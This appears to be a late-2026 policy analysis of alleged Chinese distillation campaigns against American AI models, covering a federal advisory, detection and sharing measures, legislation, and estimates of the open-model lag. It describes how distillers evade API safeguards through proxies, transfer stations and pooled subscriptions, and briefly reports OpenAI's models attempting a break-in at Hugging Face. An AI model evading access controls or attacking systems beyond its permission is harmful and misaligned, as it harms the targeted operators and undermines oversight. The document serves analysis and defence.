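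The NSA, CISA and FBI state that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication show how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, but the agencies would have to compare those answers with everything else that went into a model to find out whether they were its core.

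They also believe the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, though the advisory doesn't claim that it ordered them. Some independent evidence makes it plausible that the government knew. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training. Officials in Beijing could have read many of the same documents.

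The advisory describes developers sending requests directly through APIs, through remote cloud providers, through aggregators and through proxy services known as "transfer stations". If one route closes, software automatically moves the requests to another.

The advisory also says that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, while an API customer pays for every token, so heavy users pay less per answer with a subscription. If a $200 subscription yields answers that would cost $2,000 through the API, a team could get $200,000 worth of answers from 100 subscriptions for $20,000. The agencies advise companies to look for subscribers whose use is high relative to what they pay, new accounts that reach their limit immediately, and traffic too heavy for one person.

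*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a two-stage detection system in October with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, about half of the accounts flagged in the earlier example of a million accounts would really be copying, up from one in eleven. A flag would still be a poor basis for punishing a customer without further evidence.

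The second recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, but the advisory also reports that these developers have elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. The advice could still be sound, because testing every batch of answers takes distillers more time and money, but the alterations are unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

Last, the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators share intelligence. This broadly endorses what the Forum's members were already doing and extends it to businesses outside the Forum. The agencies also call for cooperation with allied nations.

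### Whether the model lists fit the calendar

The advisory names the American models that each developer allegedly copied, but the list for DeepSeek conflicts with public release dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve models came out.

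DeepSeek later released new versions of V3 and R1 under the same names, which explains some of the discrepancy. The table lists the first version of either released at least a month after each American model, since collecting answers and training on them takes time.

| American model | Released | First V3 or R1 version at least a month later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
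| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Every model on the list could therefore have helped train some version of V3, but the last four came out too late to help train R1, which was last updated on May 28, 2025. The period is wrong however it is interpreted, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not yet available in the middle of 2025. GPT-5, released in August, is a borderline case.

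On the most charitable reading, the agencies used "V3" for the whole series up to V3.2, meant that each American model had contributed to either V3 or R1, and gave an end date several months too early. They explain none of this in the passage on DeepSeek. They also describe R1 only as a model released in early 2025, which makes it harder to assume that they had later versions in mind.

Other entries look careless too. The agencies list GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano, names OpenAI never used for a release; they probably meant the small versions of GPT-4.1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, although OpenAI had retired the original GPT-3 models well before the campaign allegedly began in mid-2025. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although Nano Banana was Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model whose permissive licence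 allows distillation.

MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax could have used it to improve the later M2.1. The allegations about StepFun and Z.AI have no such conflict in their dates.

These mistakes do not show that the accused companies are innocent. A developer that copied GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 would still have done what the agencies allege, even if they described the dates badly. But in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models and skills without explaining how they linked the requests to the companies, so readers have to take those links on trust. Outsiders can check only a few of the advisory's details, and the errors in those are a reason to have less confidence in the rest.

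The agencies repeat Kratsios's unverified allegation from July that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable. Anthropic's report did not support this allegation. Claude Fable's answers may have reached Moonshot through a reseller or data vendor, but the passage on Moonshot contains no evidence of this.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Adding what DeepSeek might have paid for the distilled data would hardly change the total. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output in 2025, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. The agencies have a better point if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself,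 but they do not estimate that amount.

### Sanctions, export controls and bills

The government can make copying more expensive for a developer in several ways. One is to put the developer on the Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to it. According to Zhou, no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been listed for distillation by mid-October. The more important measures had reached different stages by December.

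| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | A public list of copiers, with possible sanctions | House committee approved it on April 22; apparently not law |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | No Chinese models in federal agencies | Introduced on October 1; apparently not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | No Chinese models in the Defense Department | Still a proposal in mid-October |
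| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Licences for Chinese use of advanced American chips abroad | In force since November 19 |

The Model Theft Act is the only one of the four bills written specifically against distillation. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which developers had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with false accounts. It would publish the names and send Congress a report, followed by annual updates for three years. The bill would also set up a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to send evidence to the government.

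Just Security values the bill partly because it would require findings about each developer, including the role distillation plays in its work. In the spring, the public record did not show that role for any developer. A careful report with these findings would be more useful than the September advisory, which asserts the same thing about all six companies.

A committee led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to put the copiers on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under American jurisdiction, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president something to bargain with, because a developer might stop copying to avoid sanctions. That discretion would also let the president drop the matter in exchange for a trade concession.

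Past listings suggest that the Entity List alone would not stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both for other reasons, and Anthropic accused both of distillation in September 2026. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but a company that distills models through a reseller to hide its identity does not apply for an export licence. Freezing a company's property would hurt it more because it would affect payments, hosting and licences. It could also create legal problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Industry groups have raised concerns about the burden the bill would place on cloud companies, and Just Security considers these concerns legitimate.

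The two procurement proposals would restrict government use of the copies, not the copying itself. The FIREWALL Act would require federal agencies to remove Chinese models from their systems and stop buying software that depends on them. The Senate's provision would cover models from ten companies and "derivative models", including models distilled from the banned ones. A contractor that trained a small model on Qwen's answers could lose its business with the Defense Department. The ten companies Zhou lists include Baidu, Tencent and Huawei but not StepFun, one of the six companies in the advisory, so the provision is clearly aimed at Chinese AI in general.

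Officials may also have felt less pressure to act after companies improved their own defences. Zhou reports that David Sacks said as much publicly after Anthropic's October measures, though his comments were not official policy.

The strictest measure that took effect in 2026 mainly targets access to computing power, not distillation. Chinese developers had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The rule of November 19 requires a licence for large-scale access of this kind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. Z.AI's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip into 2027 or later. One source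 attributed part of that delay to better safeguards against distillation.

It is hard to predict how the restrictions on chips and on copying will interact. A developer with few chips has more reason to copy, because a good answer from Claude can replace many attempts by the developer's own model. But training with grades from an American model takes a lot of computing power, because the developer's own model has to make all those attempts. Tighter chip controls could therefore push developers towards copying answers and away from training with grades, the method that improved a model most in published experiments. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two kinds of restriction as arriving together.

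### How Beijing and Chinese academics replied

The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", and China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. Martindale reported on September 18 that the ministry had also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain China's AI models. Until then, the United States had mostly made accusations rather than imposed constraints, and the rule on overseas computing came two months later.

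The six companies left most of the arguing to the government. In November, Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about its delayed model. That week it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. In that explanation Z.AI neither admitted nor denied copying, since a model with a new design can still be trained on answers from another company's model.

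Chinese academics have made a fuller case. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, published in May 2026, accuses Washington of turning a common technique into a security threat to protect the profits of its leading companies. The article argues that American developers spend billions of dollars training a model and lose their advantage if a competitor can obtain similar abilities cheaply. This is a reasonable explanation of the companies' motive, and close to what Bloomberg's sources said about lost profit, but it does not establish whether the accounts were fraudulent.

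The article also alleges a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early models Alpaca and Vicuna on output from OpenAI's models, and nobody accused them of theft. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers discovered this from a model name in the API's responses, and a Cursor co-founder admitted it.

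The Cursor case is a weak parallel. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, so Cursor didn't need false accounts, and its main fault was failing to give credit. Alpaca is a closer parallel, but its makers openly described what they had done and did not sell the model. The article's comparison with books is more awkward for the Americans. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train Claude, and several AI companies still defend training on other people's writing without permission.

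Fudan's article is less fair to the memorandum when it claims that American industry and government have agreed to define distillation as theft. The memorandum objects to distillation done secretly and without permission but, as the article itself notes, accepts legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development.

The article predicts that the American measures will eventually backfire by forcing Chinese developers to innovate and become self-reliant. In the short term, it expects high-quality synthetic data to become scarce and the last stages of training to suddenly cost more. The short-term prediction makes sense only if Chinese developers have been getting a lot of this data from American models.

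## Judging how much the copying matters and whether the sharing helps

How much the companies can achieve by warning each other depends on how much Chinese developers gain from copying. American security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of those developers' work, but several researchers who train open models think it gives them a useful but replaceable start.

### The case for heavy dependence

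*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the fullest argument that Chinese developers depend on copying. It reasons that these developers are well funded and compete fiercely with each other, so their continued effort to copy would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them.

Chinese companies surely gain something from copying, but it is so cheap that it could be worthwhile even if the gain is small. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's output. At $15 per million tokens, that output would have cost about $4.5 million. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so copying on that scale would pay for itself if it saved a few per cent of the cost of one run.

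CNAS also compares the amount of copied text with DeepSeek's own training data. It uses Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three February campaigns, and an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion. According to CNAS, each company's share would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company only 8 to 21 times as much, and the split was far from equal. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than it used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is stronger for MiniMax and for DeepSeek's much larger campaign in July.

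Other evidence concerns the Chinese industry as a whole. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has fewer firms like America's Scale AI, which pays experts to write training examples. Chinese developers need such examples too, so they may be getting them from American models or generating them with their own.

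CNAS argues that developers can benefit from the copying of an American model without using that model themselves. Once one Chinese company has trained a model on Claude's answers and released the weights, other companies can distil from that model instead. Anthropic's counts would then understate how much the whole industry has gained from Claude, because they include only requests made to Claude itself.

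### The case for Chinese developers' own work

Copied answers mostly enter a model early in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The sceptics think the biggest gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model has to learn from its own attempts there. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and that another model's text cannot replace them.

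*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra developer, adds that getting started is rarely the hard part. A developer also needs many varied practice environments, accurate graders, and ways to stop the model from earning rewards by cheating. Chinese developers have to build all this themselves. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

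A teacher model can help more during reinforcement learning than this argument implies. In the experiments described earlier, a teacher's grades improved a student far more than the teacher's answers did. A program can check a sum without help from Claude, but only a very capable model can judge whether some harder tasks have been done correctly. CNAS gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature.

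Technical reports by Chinese developers do not settle how much the copying matters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek says it used standard training methods and concentrated on data. Its automated systems created practice tasks with reference solutions and rewards, built environments for AI agents, and filtered the results. DeepSeek credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to this work. That supports the sceptics, because building such systems takes a lot of engineering. But distillers asked Claude for this kind of material, and DeepSeek's description of its systems does not name the models that wrote the tasks.

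Architecture is better evidence of independent work, because a developer cannot learn how to build a more efficient model by reading Claude's answers. Moonshot said that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, and attributed this to two new designs it had published, along with other changes. The other changes included better data, so the figure does not separate Moonshot's engineering from anything it may have copied.

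K3's results are also ambiguous. When the model came out in July, it topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks much of this came from distilling Opus well. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train K3, though earlier Claude models were available in time.

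If American companies blocked all copying of their models, Chinese developers could pay their own experts to write examples, as American companies do. The Zyphra essay suggests that they prefer to use models because experts are slow and expensive. The blog Interconnected likewise predicts that the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have data from their own products. The large companies may be able to manage without copying, but Anthropic attributed the biggest campaign to copy its models to one of them, Alibaba.

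### What researchers have estimated

Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, to measure the effect directly. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that training runs on this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They also can't infer the answer from what Chinese models do well. Strength in programming, for example, could come from copying, since programming may be easy to copy, or from the developers' own work, since it is commercially valuable.

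Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to estimating how much the copying matters. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI collected the available evidence on whether distillation could make up for a tenfold gap. On a science test, small Qwen models trained on R1's answers matched models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. On a mathematics test, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. Olmo 3, whose training combined distillation with other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens.

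Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation saves a developer several times its computing power across a broad range of skills, but less than ten times. Savings in computing multiply, so a threefold saving would turn a tenfold gap into one of about 3.3. Measured in multiples, that closes

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 10}\approx 0.48$$

or about half of the gap. A fivefold saving would close about 70% of it. On this estimate distillation matters a great deal, but a developer still needs its own chips, researchers and reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough, because it combines savings in data, model size and computing that are hard to compare, and none of the evidence comes from the copying campaigns themselves.

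### What American companies lose and their customers gain

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). A customer who buys a billion output tokens a month would pay $15,000 for K3 or $50,000 for Fable. If the customer chooses K3 but would otherwise have bought Fable, Anthropic loses $50,000 a month in revenue and the customer saves $35,000. Anthropic loses nothing if the customer could not have afforded Fable. The loss from copying also depends on how much worse or more expensive K3 would have been without it.

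The companies' argument about future investment is stronger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that he fears American companies will be unable to justify spending billions on new models if Chinese companies can copy them for free. Customers would lose too, because there would be fewer new models to buy or copy. But McGuire also says that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so Chinese companies still have to pay for the rest.

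Customers also benefit from being able to download Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several advantages of open-weight models. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Researchers can also study the model's parameters, which some safety research requires.

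American developers also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when it began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Using data from Claude or GPT this way would have broken their owners' terms. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's output, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American competitor legally.

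Without copying, Chinese developers would probably still have released cheap open models, but later or with less capability. Copying therefore accounts for only part of these benefits and only part of the harm.

### Hacking skills in models that anyone can download

The Forum's public-safety argument is that a student model learns its teacher's dangerous skills but not its safeguards. K3 partly fits this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system.

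But K3 was much worse at this than the best American models, which the institutes tested with external safeguards switched off. The first test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

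The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. If that is right, a model's filters also limit what other models can learn from its answers.

Moonshot's next model makes this explanation less convincing. The Next Web reported in October that an early version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot had released K3 only three months earlier, and Anthropic's filters were still in place. Moonshot probably got much of the gain from its own training or from improving the model's general programming ability.

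Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This cut the score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the failure rate, but the model still did far better than its predecessor. The removal is a real safety measure, and users cannot reverse it as easily as a trained refusal because they would have to teach the model the missing skills. The remaining high score also suggests a limit to how much hacking ability a developer can remove from a model that programs well.

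The closest public link between a copying campaign and a dangerous skill involves Zhipu. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Anthropic says Zhipu had collected security solutions for GLM-5.3 from another American company's model, but public evidence does not show how much those solutions contributed to this ability.

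Many of the dangers come from releasing a model's weights. UK AISI notes that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo its refusals easily. This also applies to open-weight models that American companies train without copying anyone. Distillation adds to the danger by bringing capabilities to open models sooner. If copying brings a hacking skill to open models after seven months instead of ten, it is responsible for what attackers do with that skill in those three months.

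UK AISI describes the interval before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. But defenders also use open models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, relied partly on open-weight models to fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models.

### Whether distillation weakens export controls

American restrictions on chip exports are meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. Distillation partly gets around them, because the American company does the computing that produces each answer. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation is worth several times a developer's own computing power, and the controls have a serious gap.

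IAPS points out that chip restrictions also limit distillation, because the developer still needs computing power to train on the answers. McGuire therefore recommends cutting Chinese companies off from American chips rather than relying on attempts to stop the copying, which he thinks cannot fully succeed.

Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. It did not estimate the effect of stopping distillation alone. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

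### The charge of double standards

After the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown, translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Critics also make the broader charge that American companies trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors, and now object when others train on those models' output.

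The companies reply that they object to how the distillers got the answers. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but complains that the distillers used false accounts, evaded regional restrictions and broke its terms of service. The companies defend their own training as fair use. McGuire adds that the leading American companies do not distil from each other's models.

This answer is good on the false accounts, because nobody needs a false identity to read a public web page. It is weaker on consent, because an author who published a novel in 1995 had no chance to set terms for AI training, and many websites forbid automated copying in terms much like Anthropic's. After its settlement over pirated books, Anthropic also cannot claim that it always acquired its own material properly.

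The companies have also enforced their rules selectively. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that American academics and small developers had worried for years about breaking the ban on training competing models, but that no company had acted against them. The Chinese campaigns were much larger and more deceptive, which could justify treating them differently. Even so, the companies would have a stronger case if they published which uses they tolerate.

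### How to tell whether the sharing works

Someone who wanted to judge the companies' exchange of warnings could use five measures. The table gives the closest published figure for each.

| Measure | Sign of success | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first detection to a block at another company | It gets shorter | OpenAI took 27 days to shut down the July campaign on its own service |
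| Campaigns found only through a partner's warning | There are more of them | None in the Forum's February update or May brief |
| Cost per usable answer | It rises | Anthropic's new defences cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99% |
| Wrongful bans | There are few | A false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's detection system |
| Lag between closed and open models | It grows | Several estimates, mostly between two and ten months |

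Each of the first four figures either describes what a single company did or leaves out what matters most. OpenAI's 27 days is how long it took to stop a campaign itself, not how long another company took after a warning. Anthropic's false-positive rate covers accounts that its system flagged, some of which the company may have cleared before banning anyone. A count of successful appeals would be more useful, especially if it showed which bans followed a partner's warning.

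Anthropic's figure for collected data can give a rough idea of cost. If a distiller spends as much as before but gets 90% less data, each answer costs ten times as much, and at 99% less, a hundred times as much. But the distiller can switch to another company's model, so the price it has to pay depends on the cheapest model good enough to learn from. Sharing could raise that price by improving every company's defences at once, whereas Anthropic's measures protect only Claude.

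No single measure is enough to judge whether the sharing helps. A company could block accounts faster by immediately banning every one that matched a warning, but would also ban many more innocent customers. It could avoid wrongful bans by ignoring the warnings.

The most useful of the five figures is the number of campaigns found only through a warning, which a company could work out from its own records. Suppose a warning matches 500 copying accounts and the recipient had already flagged 420 of them. The warning contributed at most 80, and fewer if the recipient would soon have found some of those anyway. The Forum could publish a yearly total without naming customers or revealing how its members detect distillers. Congress could ask for these numbers before it gives the companies an antitrust exemption.

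### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag is the most widely quoted of the five measures. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. These figures do not appear in his written testimony, so it is hard to know how he arrived at them or when the longer lead applied.

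UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack, then measured how long after the first closed model with about the same results each open model was released. Open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes only the best open model.

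Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and got different results for public and private tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used different indexes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Raschka counted the lag in days.

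| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 | 64 days |
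| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days |

Developers can practise for a public test or accidentally train on its questions, which is harder with a private test. Public tests therefore probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are.

The estimates even differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb found the widest gap, almost ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap was then about 3 points on Epoch AI's index, and it grew to about 9 by November. Chinese models therefore appear to have been catching up if the comparison starts from V3, but to have fallen behind again if it starts from R1.

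Researchers sometimes disagree about which closed model an open one has matched. SemiAnalysis judged DeepSeek's V3 about equal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, while yaroslavvb matched V3 to the older Claude 3 Opus.

### Why the lag cannot show what distillation or sharing does

A lag in months can shrink even if Chinese models get no closer in ability. If $G$ is the gap in points on an index and $v$ is the number of points that the best closed models gain each month, the lag is roughly

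$$L\approx\frac{G}{v}$$

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, which implies that closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If they gained 4 points a month instead and the gap stayed at 8, the lag would fall to two months. Chinese developers would appear to be catching up twice as fast, although only the American companies had changed their pace.

Release dates also distort the measured lag. All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available, but the company may already have had it for months. If Anthropic gives a model to trusted partners first and releases it publicly three months later, the measured lag of an open model that matches it will be three months shorter. Companies restrict releases partly to prevent distillation, so a successful defence could shorten the published lag.

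The lag also grows by a day for each day that passes without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind 29 days later, on December 3.

Comparing Chinese open models with American ones doesn't reliably show how much copying helps. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models on December 3, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if American companies obey the ban on training with Claude's answers and Moonshot does not, the three-month difference could have other causes, because Amazon and Moonshot also have different researchers, chips and priorities. Amazon may also legally learn from Chinese open models that were trained on Claude's answers.

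Future changes will be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure could be the reason. Models released soon after October are also weak evidence about the new defences, because their developers had collected much of the training data before then.

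The effect of sharing is even harder to see in the lag. A warning can change the lag only after it has stopped some copying, the loss of those answers has weakened a model's training, and the weaker model has come out months later. The Forum's members agreed to share information in March 2025, and UK AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking has since fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The lag might have fallen further without the sharing, so the drop doesn't mean the sharing failed.
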